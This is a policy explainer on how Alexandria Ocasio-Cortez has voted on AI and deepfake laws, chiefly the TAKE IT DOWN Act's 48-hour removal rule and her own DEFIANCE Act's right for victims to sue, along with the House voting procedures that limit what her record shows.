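# How Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has voted on AI and deepfake laws written by others

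## Her role in the House and what a recorded vote can show

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives for New York's 14th district, in the Bronx and Queens. She won the seat in 2018, according to the Cook Political Report's *New York NY-14 House*, and took office in January 2019. She was then 29 and the youngest woman ever elected to Congress, as CBS News noted in *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez projected to win second term in House*. In AI policy she is known mainly for her own bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. She has also had to vote on AI measures that other members wrote. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes platforms remove intimate images that victims report, and budget and defense bills have included AI clauses among many unrelated provisions. What her votes on those measures show about her views depends a good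 deal on the voting procedure.

### The task force and the committee

Ocasio-Cortez joined a bipartisan House task force on AI when the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set it up on February 20, 2024. Each leader chose twelve of its 24 members, according to the announcement from the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led the group. Its job was to write a report with guiding principles and broad recommendations, as GZERO Media explained in *House launches bipartisan AI task force*. It had no power to make law. The task force delivered its report on December 17, 2024, and the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024) lists her as a member. Lieu said there that the report reflected a "shared vision". But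 a joint report by 24 people from both parties is bound to be a compromise, so it is weak evidence of what any one member thinks, and Ocasio-Cortez's membership does not show that she supported a particular recommendation.

Her current committee matters more because she votes there. She won a seat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee on January 7, 2025. In her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Statement on Joining the Powerful House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2025), she spoke of health care, climate change and the working class but did not mention AI or technology. But the committee handles much of technology law. Its *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025) place consumer protection, interstate commerce and communications regulation under its jurisdiction, along with energy and most health policy. The roster in those rules has 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats, so she is in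 the minority.

She does not sit on Communications and Technology, the subcommittee closest to online platforms. The committee's Democrats placed her on Energy, Health, and Oversight instead, as Ledbetter (2025) reported in *AOC Will Not Have a Seat on House Communications Panel*. A full committee usually starts from the text its subcommittee produced, so she normally gets her first vote on a communications bill after the subcommittee has revised it.

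### Intimate images, forgeries and Section 230

Nonconsensual intimate imagery, or NCII, means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, whether real or fake, shared without that person's consent. Paris Hilton, the media personality who has campaigned for DEFIANCE, has been a victim of both real and fake NCII. A former boyfriend leaked a real video of her when she was 19, and she says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).

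The TAKE IT DOWN and DEFIANCE Acts both use the term "digital forgery" for a realistic fake intimate image of a real person, made with AI or other software. The term is narrower than "deepfake", which in ordinary use also covers a politician's cloned voice or an invented speech.

Section 230, a 1996 law, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. One part bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else supplied. The other protects a service that in good faith removes material it finds objectionable. Courts applying the first part ask whether a claim would hold the service liable for acting as a publisher. On that ground they have dismissed claims of defamation, negligence and housing discrimination, according to *Section 230* (2024) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. A person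 who finds a forgery of herself on a social network therefore usually cannot win damages from the network for hosting it, and has to pursue whoever made or posted it. The shield does not cover material that a company developed itself, according to a longer Congressional Research Service overview, also titled *Section 230* (2024). That limit is harder to apply when the platform's own AI tool makes the image.

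### Votes in committee

A House bill that advances usually goes through a markup, the committee meeting at which members debate and amend it. The chair chooses the text the committee works from. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the House of Representatives* (2025), every provision in that text stays unless a member proposes a change and a majority agrees, so the burden is on members who object. Amendments are therefore the main way for a member of the minority to put a specific disagreement on record.

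The chair first takes a voice vote on each amendment: members call out "aye" or "no", and the chair judges which side won. No one records how each member voted. Members who want names on record must ask for a roll call, and on Energy and Commerce one-fifth of those present must back the request, which means eleven if all 54 members attend. The committee must then post the result within 24 hours of the meeting's end, with the names of those who voted each way and those who were present but did not vote. The House banned proxy voting in committee in 1995, so members can no longer have a colleague vote for them when they are absent.

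A roll call on an amendment is often the most precise evidence in a voting record because it can isolate one clause. If a committee votes on whether to strike a single section, a member's vote concerns that section and little else. However, only a member who voted on the winning side may move to reconsider a vote, so a member who expects to lose because colleagues are absent will sometimes vote against her own view in order to reopen the question later. This is rare enough that an amendment vote can usually be taken at face value, but when one looks odd, it is worth checking what happened next in the meeting.

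The markup ends with a vote on a motion to order the bill reported, which means sending it to the full House with the committee's amendments and a recommendation to pass it. More than half of the committee must be present. The committee can recommend changes to the bill's text, but it cannot make them or pass the bill itself. A yes vote is reasonable evidence that the member wants the bill to go forward, but weaker evidence that she likes the current text, because she may be counting on further changes before the bill reaches the floor. A member who supports the bill's aim may still vote no because she has just lost an amendment she thought essential.

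### Votes on the floor

On the House floor, too, most questions begin with a voice vote. The Congressional Research Service's *House Voting Procedures* (2023) states that "There is no record of how an individual Member votes on a voice vote." There is also no record of whether Ocasio-Cortez was in the chamber. A division vote, in which members stand to be counted, produces totals without names. The record includes names only when the House takes the yeas and nays, which one-fifth of those present can demand, or what House rules call a recorded vote, which needs the support of 44 members. Both give an outside reader the same information, and "roll-call vote" can refer to either.

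If a bill passed by voice vote, nobody can truthfully claim that Ocasio-Cortez voted for it. One can infer at most that too few members cared to force a roll call.

This is a large gap in the record because the House decides most bills considered under suspension of the rules, its fast-track procedure, by voice vote. A single motion both sets aside the ordinary rules and passes the bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules in the House* (2022), debate lasts at most 40 minutes, members cannot offer amendments on the floor, and passage takes two-thirds of those voting. Members can make the motion only if the Speaker chooses to recognize them.

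In the 2023–2024 Congress, the House considered 681 of its 1,032 measures under suspension of the rules. It approved 447 of them by voice vote and held recorded votes on the other 234, about a third, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* (2025). The House spent an average of about twelve minutes considering each measure.

When a suspension bill goes to a roll call, a yes vote is fairly easy to interpret. Such bills often deal with one subject, and floor amendments are barred, so a member who votes yes accepts the whole text. Her vote shows that she prefers the bill to no law, but not that she would have written it the same way. It also does little to distinguish her from her colleagues, because House leaders pick bills that they expect to get the required two-thirds. Of the 545 House bills that they first brought up under suspension in 2023–2024, only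 nine fell short.

A no vote on such a bill stands out more and is harder to interpret. Because one vote decides both the bill and the fast procedure, a member may be objecting to the bill itself or to the hurry. She may think its defects call for amendments and a proper debate. A bill that fails this way can still pass later, as one of the nine did under ordinary procedure, which requires only a simple majority.

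### Large packages

Complex or contentious bills, including most big spending and policy packages, normally reach the floor under a special rule instead. This is a resolution from the House Rules Committee, adopted by the House, that sets how long members may debate a bill and which amendments, if any, they may offer. A closed rule permits no amendments. The House Rules Committee Democrats (2025), in a staff report openly attacking the Republican majority, counted 115 closed rules in 2023–2024, which they called a record, and complained that the majority blocks seven of every ten amendments that members submit. Rhetoric aside, a member who dislikes one page of a package often cannot vote on that page separately and gets only a single vote on the whole package.

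In March 2024, for example, the House passed a spending package by 286 to 134, with 112 Republicans and 22 Democrats voting no. The two groups probably had different objections, but the tally counts their votes the same way.

Political scientists face the same problem when they use roll calls to place members of Congress on a left-right scale. The standard methods assume that people who vote together think alike. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) points out that this assumption fails on "ends against the middle" votes, where members from opposite wings reject the same bill for opposite reasons.

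*$\ell_0$-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) ranked the members of the House of 2019–2020, Ocasio-Cortez's first term, from 0 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. A conventional model put her at 0.475, close to the middle of the chamber. A model that allows for protest votes put her at 0.032, and no other legislator moved as far between the two. In simulations in which four legislators each cast 80 protest votes, the conventional model also misplaced the protesters, while the adjusted model did not. The House estimates cover votes on every subject, not AI in particular. They still give a reason for caution in interpreting her no votes, because assuming that she shared the motives of the Republicans who voted with her would make one of the most left-wing members of the House look like a centrist.

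A no vote on a thousand-page package shows very little about what Ocasio-Cortez thought of any one clause, unless she explained herself. A yes vote shows hardly more, since she may have accepted a clause she disliked for the sake of the rest. A statement that names the clause, made around the time of the vote, is good evidence of her view. A general complaint about the package is much weaker evidence, and an explanation that first appears months later, when the politics may have shifted, falls somewhere between the two. Even a good statement is evidence only of the reason she chose to give in public, and she may have had others.

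A voting record also depends on what party leaders bring to the floor, and members sometimes miss votes on purpose. *Semantic Scaling* (2024), a paper on measuring political ideology with language models, cites earlier research on both points and concludes that roll calls are not ideal for estimating legislators' beliefs without bias. When Republicans control the House, they choose most of the AI measures that Ocasio-Cortez votes on. If she has no vote on an AI issue, it is usually because the House never held one.

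### Bills she led and bills she only voted on

Sponsoring a bill is better evidence of what a member wants the law to be than voting for a colleague's bill, which shows what she is willing to accept. A sponsor chooses the problem and the remedy, and she puts her name to the text before a vote forces her to take a side. Cosponsoring a bill that someone else wrote is closer to sponsoring than to voting, because cosponsors also take a position before they have to.

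DEFIANCE, the main AI bill that Ocasio-Cortez has led, shows that a voting record may contain little about the measure a member cares about most. The Senate passed it on January 13, 2026. The House left the Senate's bill "at the desk", meaning that it went to no committee and waited for the leadership to call it up (Semblen, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*), and CBS News reported it as still stalled on November 17. Ocasio-Cortez blames the delay on her name being on the bill, as DeFrank (2026) reported in *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*. House procedure can neither confirm nor refute her account of other people's motives, but it does make such a delay easy. Of the minority party's measures that reached the House floor in 2023–2024, 87 percent got there through suspension of the rules, which requires the Speaker's consent. Without that consent, DEFIANCE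 has had no House floor vote, and the existing House roll calls on deepfakes and AI are on bills that other people wrote.

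## Her vote for the TAKE IT DOWN Act and how its removal rule works

The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on April 28, 2025, by 409 votes to 2. Ocasio-Cortez voted yes (Congressional Record, 2025, roll call 104). Two Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri, voted no, and 22 members did not vote. The act makes it a federal crime to publish real or forged intimate images of people without their consent. It also gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a valid request. It became law on May 19, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

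Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote the Senate bill and led it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*. María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, introduced a matching House bill in January 2025. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 633* (2025), lists five colleagues from both parties who introduced it with her, and Ocasio-Cortez is not among them.

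### The committee markup

Ocasio-Cortez could first vote on the bill on April 8, 2025, when the Energy and Commerce Committee marked it up. The committee's only earlier hearing on it was in the subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, where she does not sit. Democrats offered five amendments, none of which succeeded, and the full committee approved the bill 49 to 1.

Republicans had a procedural reason to refuse changes. The Senate had already passed its bill unanimously, so passing the same text in the House would send it straight to the president. Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chair, told members that keeping the Senate's wording could bring a floor vote soon after the Easter break, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Committee Passes Take It Down Act 49-1* (2025). Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, accused the majority of "categorically refusing"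 to amend the bill. Some Democrats were impatient too. Republican leaders had taken the bill out of a spending package in December 2024, and Debbie Dingell of Michigan said at the markup that it "should already be law", as Broadband Breakfast's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes House Commerce, But Not Without a Fight* (2025) reported.

Kathy Castor of Florida tried to attach the Kids Online Safety Act, a separate bill on children's use of online services, but lost 20 to 31. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican who had introduced that bill with her in 2024, opposed attaching it because he thought the bill was not ready and would "kill" TAKE IT DOWN. Darren Soto, also of Florida, proposed that TAKE IT DOWN not take effect until the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, got their jobs back. President Trump had recently fired them from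 the FTC, the consumer protection agency that enforces the removal rule. Soto's proposal failed 22 to 28.

Dingell's amendment to ensure the bill covered both authentic images and forgeries failed by the same margin. Pallone proposed a safeguard against people who impersonate victims to get material removed, and the committee rejected it by voice vote. Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts offered parts of his own privacy bill as an amendment, argued for changing Section 230, and then withdrew the amendment.

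Ocasio-Cortez's committee votes are less certain than her floor vote. House rules require a committee to list its recorded votes in its report on a bill, but the web version of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites* (2025) has only a placeholder where the tallies belong. POPVOX's *Markup of Markup of 26 Bills* (2025) lists vote sheets for the Soto, Dingell and Castor amendments and for the bill itself. Press coverage of the committee's final vote named only Yvette Clarke of New York, the one member who voted no, so Ocasio-Cortez either voted yes or did not vote. A yes is much more likely, because she spoke at the markup and voted for the bill on the floor.

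If the parties split cleanly, the totals mean that 22 of the 24 Democrats backed Soto's amendment and 22 backed Dingell's, so Ocasio-Cortez probably voted for both. Her vote on Castor's amendment is harder to infer. It drew 31 noes and the committee had 30 Republicans, so at least one Democrat voted against it. Her position on Pallone's amendment, the one closest to the design of the removal rule, is unknown because the committee decided it by voice vote.

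### What the floor vote adds

Clarke's objection in committee was more about the administration than deepfakes. She criticized the administration broadly and cited the FTC firings, according to Privacy Daily. Twenty days later she voted for the bill on the floor, as did Pallone, Castor, Soto, Dingell and Auchincloss, who had all tried to change it. Democrats voted 202 to 0 in favor and Republicans 207 to 2, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of April 28, 2025* (2025).

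Democrats had also been united minutes earlier, when they voted 202 to 0 for a bill on safety standards for lithium-ion batteries, which 42 Republicans opposed. Ocasio-Cortez accepted the removal rule by voting yes, but her vote doesn't show whether she shared Pallone's wish for a safeguard against impersonators, because he voted yes too.

Her remarks to the committee help explain why she wanted a law. "This issue has completely exploded very rapidly, right under our noses," she said, according to Broadband Breakfast, adding that deepfake harassment in schools had affected one in eight teenagers. Norwood News, a Bronx newspaper, gives her statistic more precisely, reporting that one in eight teenagers know a friend who has been targeted this way. The share who are victims could be much smaller, since one victim may have many friends.

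She made that more precise statement in support of DEFIANCE. She also spoke as a survivor of sexual assault and a target of deepfake pornography, and said that Congress has "a moral obligation to stop this harm", according to the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates*. She described women losing jobs and teenagers changing schools, harms that are a reason to remove images quickly as well as to let victims sue. But she was arguing for a different bill, so her words are good evidence of why she cares about the problem but much weaker evidence of her view of a 48-hour deadline.

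### The crimes and their penalties

The act's criminal part covers real intimate images and digital forgeries in separate clauses. Under the text printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's report, the clause on forgeries of adults applies only if the defendant knowingly published the forgery online without the person's consent. The forgery must not show something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, and it must not be a matter of public concern. The defendant must also have intended the publication to cause psychological, financial or reputational harm, or it must have caused such harm.

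For a forgery of a minor, prosecutors must instead prove intent either to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. They do not have to prove harm. These clauses do not cover images that amount to child pornography, which remain subject to other federal law.

Publishing either a real image or a forgery carries up to two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and up to three if the person is a minor. Threatening to publish one is also a crime when the aim is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. This matters for sextortion, because a blackmailer who demands money or more images may not yet have any image to publish. A threat to publish a real image carries the same maximum sentence as publishing it, while a threat involving a forgery carries up to 18 months for an adult victim and 30 months for a minor. The court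 must order anyone convicted of publishing to pay restitution and forfeit any proceeds.

Under the act, agreeing to the making of an image or sending it to someone does not count as consent to its publication. The act exempts disclosures made reasonably and in good faith to police, in court filings, for medical or educational purposes, or to report unlawful content. It also exempts people who publish intimate images of themselves.

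The forgery clause applies only to publishing, and a separate clause covers threats, although one passage of the committee's report describes creating such images as an offense. Someone who makes a forgery of a classmate but never publishes it or threatens to publish it has not broken this part of the law.

### From request to removal

The removal rule does not depend on a prosecution. Congress gave platforms a year from enactment, until May 19, 2026, to set up a process for removal requests.

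The person shown in the image can send the request, or an authorized representative can do so. A valid request has four parts, which Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, the company's notice to users, sets out:

- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information to find the material, such as its web address
- a brief good-faith statement that someone published it without consent
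- contact details

The list does not include a police report, court order or proof of identity. A frightened teenager can therefore use the process, but impersonation is also easier.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies. Software can readily match exact copies, but a cropped or altered version is not identical, so a victim may have to report it separately. In advice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), the FTC tells victims that platforms must take down the images and copies of them within 48 hours. A victim who relies on that summary may expect a wider search than the act requires. The FTC also treats deepfakes as covered, the reading Dingell had wanted to secure in the text.

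A platform is not liable for removing content in good faith. If it fails to reasonably comply with a valid removal request, the act treats the failure as a violation of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, so the FTC can seek civil penalties. The victim has no right under the act to sue the platform.

A "covered platform" is a website, online service or app that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for what users post, such as messages, videos, images, games or audio. Sites that publish nonconsensual intimate images as a regular part of their business also count, whoever supplies the material. Internet access providers and email are exempt, as are services whose content is mostly chosen by the provider, if any chat or comments are incidental to it. A film streaming service with a comment box would ordinarily qualify for this last exemption, but a site that regularly publishes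 nonconsensual intimate images cannot.

### Objections and replies

Critics of the removal rule complain most about false requests. Someone who wants a lawful image taken down could pose as the person in it. The platform then has two days to decide, and removing the image without much investigation is the safer choice, because the act protects good-faith removals even when they are mistaken, while wrongly leaving a reported image up risks an FTC case. The rule doesn't penalize people who send false requests, although the signature and good-faith statement may deter some of them. Pallone aimed his amendment at this problem. In his minority views, printed with the committee's report, he wrote that the majority had given too little thought to "loopholes and unintended consequences".

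The act gives the person who posted the image no right to contest its removal. US copyright law, which has a similar notice system, lets posters file a counter-notice and makes people liable for knowingly false claims, but TAKE IT DOWN does neither. Platforms can offer their own appeals but do not have to. The exceptions for matters of public concern and good-faith disclosure are in the act's criminal clauses, so a post may be removed even if the poster could not be prosecuted for it.

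The best reply is that delay helps the abuser. The committee stresses in its report that an image left online can keep spreading, perhaps forever, and that this compounds the victim's trauma. That is a strong reason not to hold a hearing before removal, but a weaker reason not to allow an appeal afterwards, because the image would already be down while the platform considered the case.

Salazar answered concerns about free speech more directly in *My TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House*, pointing to the exceptions for good-faith sharing and to the "reasonable person" standard, which is meant to limit the law's coverage of AI-made images to realistic ones. An obvious cartoon of a politician should therefore fall outside the law. The standard considerably narrows how far the law reaches satire, but it does not help when someone makes a false claim about a genuine image published with consent.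 If a court struck down the removal rule, the act's severability clause would keep the criminal provisions in force.

Encryption raises a different problem. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, supported the criminal provisions but wanted the bill to state that it does not cover private messaging, Privacy Daily reported. On an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company cannot inspect a reported image or search for copies unless it weakens the encryption or scans messages on users' devices. The act exempts email by name but not private messaging, and its definition of a covered platform mentions "messages". A messaging company could argue that it does not mainly run a public forum, or that it cannot remove copies it does not know about. Both defenses are plausible, but the FTC or a court would have to accept them. Trahan also voted for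 the bill on the floor.

Democrats had two worries about the FTC. Kim Schrier of Washington feared that it would do too little. Without the commissioners who would enforce the removal of images, she told colleagues, "you're going to get nothing". The other worry was that if a president can dismiss commissioners at will, the agency will pursue companies the White House dislikes and leave its friends alone. In his minority views, Pallone argued that Congress had given the FTC members from more than one party, with protection against dismissal, so that it could act "without fear or favor", and he called the firings unlawful. The phrase "reasonably comply" makes selective enforcement easier, since someone has to judge what was reasonable.

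Republicans at the markup mostly answered these points by objecting to delay. John James of Michigan called Soto's amendment a "thinly veiled delay tactic". Soto's proposal would have held up the whole act until the commissioners returned, so the charge had some basis, but it left open whether the agency would enforce the law fairly. Axios (2025) reported on the day of the markup that a former Biden official known as an opponent of large technology companies had also defended the bill against constitutional and Democratic concerns.

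Supporters could also cite a broad coalition. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* describes victims' groups, police organizations and technology companies pressing House leaders for a vote, and Salazar lists Meta, Google, TikTok, X and Snap among the backers. These companies' support suggests that the largest platforms thought the deadline was acceptable. That does little to reassure someone whose lawful post is removed, because the mistake barely harms the platform.

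Ocasio-Cortez's reported remarks at the markup do not address false requests, appeals, encryption or the FTC's independence. The meeting lasted four hours and the coverage quotes her only briefly, so she may have said more.

### Enforcement since May 2026

By May 20, 2026, the day after the removal rule's deadline, the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites urging them to comply, according to Newsroom America. That is some evidence against Schrier's prediction that nothing would happen. But a warning letter takes an agency little effort, and it is neither a finding that a site broke the law nor a penalty. Judging whether enforcement is selective would require comparing the sites that received letters with similar sites that did not.

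The agency has also set up a complaints website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published on September 23, directs victims there if a platform has not removed an image or responded within 48 hours. These complaints can help the FTC find platforms that ignore requests, but they are a poor way to find the errors critics fear most, wrongful removals of lawful images, because the people affected have no missed deadline to report.

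## How the right to sue in her DEFIANCE Act differs from removal

Under TAKE IT DOWN, a victim can ask a platform to remove an image, but only the FTC can act against a platform that ignores her, and it is up to federal prosecutors whether to charge the person who published the image. The DEFIANCE Act would let her sue that person herself. Ocasio-Cortez leads the bill in the House with Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican. The bill would extend a right to sue that already exists for real images, so the older law is the best guide to how it would work.

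### The 2022 right to sue over real images

Congress created the existing right to sue in one section of a large 2022 spending act. A person can sue in federal court anyone who discloses a real intimate image of her without her consent. She has to show that the defendant knew she had not consented or recklessly disregarded whether she had, which roughly means ignoring an obvious risk. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to one person, does not count as consent to its wider distribution.

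A victim who wins can recover either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs and reasonable lawyers' fees. The court can also order the defendant to stop displaying or disclosing the image, according to the relief clause reprinted on CustomsMobile. The Department of Justice's guide for victims, *Sharing of Intimate Images Without Consent*, lists the main exceptions. Victims cannot sue over good-faith disclosures, such as a report to police, or over commercial pornography, unless someone produced it by force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion.

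The fixed sum means a victim doesn't have to put a dollar amount on her humiliation. In a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, a woman sued over a private video she had sent to a romantic partner. She alleged that the defendant had obtained it and shared it on Facebook. She claimed no actual damages and asked for the $150,000 instead.

The 2022 law does not mention forgeries. If someone pasted a woman's face onto another person's naked body, she would have to argue that the law covers the image anyway.

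### What DEFIANCE would add

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, as the Senate passed it on January 13, 2026, would settle that question by adding "intimate digital forgery" to the 2022 law. As in TAKE IT DOWN, the fake must show an identifiable person and look authentic to a reasonable viewer. Labeling the image as fake is not a defense. A face, a birthmark, or information displayed with the image, such as a name in a caption, can identify the person.

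A victim could sue anyone who, without her consent, knowingly:

- made or kept the forgery, intending to disclose it
- disclosed it
- asked for it and received it
- made it with no plan to share it, if it harmed her or was reasonably likely to

The person suing must always prove that the defendant knew she had not consented or recklessly disregarded that fact. If he made the forgery with no plan to share it, she must also prove that he knew of, or recklessly disregarded, the harm or its likelihood. She does not have to prove harm for the other acts. TAKE IT DOWN's crime of publishing a forgery of an adult, by contrast, requires harm or an intent to cause it.

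The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue someone who asks for and receives a forgery of them, whereas the right to sue over real images would still cover only disclosure. Someone who receives a forgery without asking for it and does not pass it on would not be liable.

The bill would keep the 2022 law's $150,000 in damages and raise it to $250,000 if the defendant acted in connection with actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment of the victim, or if his conduct directly caused someone else to commit or attempt these acts. A victim could instead claim her actual losses, including the defendant's profits. She would have to prove only his gross revenue, and he would have to prove his expenses. This would help her against someone who sells forgeries. The court could also award punitive damages and order him to delete or destroy the image, whereas the 2022 law mentions only orders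 to stop displaying or disclosing it.

Suing over an intimate image can draw more attention to it. The court could therefore let the victim use a pseudonym. It could also have her personal details removed from public filings or seal the documents, and keep the image in its custody while the two sides exchange evidence. Aikey (2026), in a University of Cincinnati law review article that supports the bill, writes that all plaintiffs could use pseudonyms, but under the Senate's text the judge "may" permit this and does not have to.

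A victim would have ten years to sue, counted from the day she reasonably discovers the violation or turns 18, whichever is later. The 2022 law has no deadline of its own. DEFIANCE would also leave in place state laws that protect victims at least as well.

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected to an earlier version of the DEFIANCE Act in the Senate in June 2024, arguing that it was too broad and that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits, according to Semblen. The 2026 text would allow suits against "any person" who knowingly discloses a forgery, but another clause preserves existing federal law, including Section 230, so a flood of suits against ordinary social networks looks unlikely. This also means that neither act would normally let victims sue a network that ignored their requests. Section 230 may not protect a company whose own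 AI tool made the forgery, but the victim would still have to show that the company "knowingly produced" it, which could be difficult if the tool works automatically.

### The two acts compared

The table compares TAKE IT DOWN's removal rule with DEFIANCE's right to sue. It leaves out TAKE IT DOWN's criminal provisions, under which prosecutors must prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt.

| | TAKE IT DOWN (removal) | DEFIANCE (right to sue) |
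|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The victim sends a request and the platform removes the image | The victim sues the person responsible |
| What triggers the duty | A valid request | Disclosing a real image, or making, keeping, sharing or soliciting a forgery, under the conditions above |
| Speed | 48 hours | No set time; early court orders are possible, but a final judgment can take years |
| Standard of proof | A signed good-faith statement, with no court involved | The ordinary civil standard: more likely than not |
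| What the victim receives | Removal of the image and known identical copies | $150,000, $250,000 or actual losses, plus legal costs; possibly punitive damages and a deletion order |
| Who enforces | The FTC | The victim, through a federal court |
| What it leaves uncovered | Compensation, altered copies, private files | Makers whom nobody can identify, defendants who cannot pay and, usually, platforms |

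### One image under both acts

Suppose a classmate puts a 19-year-old student's face on a nude image and posts it on a social network and a small image forum. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the student can send each site a removal request without knowing who made the image. Each site then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies on its own service, but neither has to warn the other. If the forum ignores her, she can complain to the FTC, but she cannot make the agency act.

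Under the DEFIANCE Act she could also sue the classmate. She would have to show that he knowingly posted the image or knowingly made it to share, and that he knew or recklessly disregarded that she had not consented. The point about consent should not be hard to prove if he never asked her. She could claim $150,000 and her legal costs. The bill sets the fixed sum per lawsuit, not per posting, so the posting on the second site would probably not double it. She could claim $250,000 if a stranger saw the image and began stalking her because of it.

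The court could order the classmate to delete his files and take down his posts. The order would not apply to a stranger who had already saved a copy, so she would still need the removal requests. But if the classmate had made the image and never posted it, platforms would have nothing to remove, and of the two acts, only DEFIANCE might help her. She could also sue a friend of his who had asked for the image and received it.

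If the victim were 15, a guardian could sue for her. The 2022 law bars the defendant from acting as that guardian, which matters when the abuser is a relative. She could also wait, since the ten-year limit for suing would not start before her 18th birthday.

If the classmate used a throwaway account and she does not know who he is, the removal process works as before. A lawsuit needs a defendant, so she would have to subpoena the sites and internet providers for account records. Aikey warns that the subpoenas may not identify him if he used public Wi-Fi or an overseas connection, and that the search can be expensive. She has ten years to sue, but that period starts when she discovers the violation, even if she does not yet know who is responsible.

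If the victim knows who the defendant is but he has no money, she can still get an order to delete the image. She may collect little of the $150,000 unless he earns money later. Her legal costs are also a problem, because the bill makes the defendant pay them and offers no public fund if he can't. A lawyer who expects to be paid out of the winnings may turn down the case.

### Recourse and the cost of suing

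Ocasio-Cortez presents the two acts as parts of one remedy. According to her office, she called TAKE IT DOWN a "tremendous step" at the Capitol on January 22, 2026, but argued that taking content down was not enough. She said that law "gave us removal" and DEFIANCE "will give us recourse and restitution." She said this almost nine months after voting for TAKE IT DOWN, but it is good evidence that she approves of removal and considers it insufficient. She had also argued for a right to sue well before that vote, at a roundtable her office described in September 2024.

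Her summary simplifies both acts. TAKE IT DOWN also provides for restitution, but only if prosecutors win a case. DEFIANCE would provide for some removal too, by letting courts order deletion. Its main addition for victims of forgeries is that they could sue without waiting for a prosecutor.

The difference matters when the same person keeps making images. At the 2024 roundtable, Omny Miranda Martone, who founded the Sexual Violence Prevention Association and is a victim of deepfake pornography, said that having no legal options led to "repeat attacks from the same person". Removing each image would not have stopped that person from making another.

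When TAKE IT DOWN passed the House in April 2025, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs, called suing under the 2022 law "incredibly impractical". It said that lawsuits are slow and expensive and can make victims relive their trauma, and that it is not always clear who published the image.

Courts can move faster than this suggests. In a 2024 case under the 2022 law, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana found at an early stage that a woman was likely to succeed, which is one of the conditions for a court order before trial. But the case also supports the warning about trauma. The defendant offered no rebuttal evidence and only cross-examined her, and a pseudonym does not protect a victim from cross-examination.

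The DEFIANCE Act would do less about the cost of suing. The 2022 law already let plaintiffs recover a fixed sum and lawyers' fees when suing was described in the release as impractical. Larger awards would make winning worth more and might attract more lawyers, but somebody would still have to pay for the case until it was won.

The most serious weakness is that victims may not be able to find out who made a forgery, as the bill's own findings state. Aikey fears that the right to sue could remain "largely symbolic" without further measures. One of her proposals is to make AI companies embed hidden data in images that could link each image to a user's account, which a court could order the company to reveal. Another is to check the identity of people who use tools capable of making realistic sexual images. Neither is in the bill, and both would be hard to enforce for software that people run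 on their own computers.

Some victims, however, know whom to sue. Elliston Berry, whom the Senate Commerce Committee quotes in the same release, was 14 when a boy at her school made deepfakes of her. But a schoolboy is unlikely to be able to pay $150,000 in damages.

Cruz's argument is strongest as a case for removing images first. Explicit forgeries of the singer Taylor Swift drew more than 47 million views on X in 2024 before the platform suspended the account that had posted them, as Aikey recounts, and no later award of damages could undo that. But this is no reason to deny victims a lawsuit as well, and Cruz did not block one. DEFIANCE passed the Senate by unanimous consent, so any senator could have objected. Neither his committee's release nor Ocasio-Cortez's January remarks include figures on how many victims have sued since 2022 or how much they have collected, which would be the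 best test of what a right to sue is worth in practice.

### The stalled House vote

The Senate also passed a version of DEFIANCE in July 2024, but the House did not pass it. The current House bill has been with the Judiciary Committee since Ocasio-Cortez introduced it on May 21, 2025, according to Fox News' *AOC offers rare praise to late Sen Graham* (2026). It has nearly 60 cosponsors from both parties.

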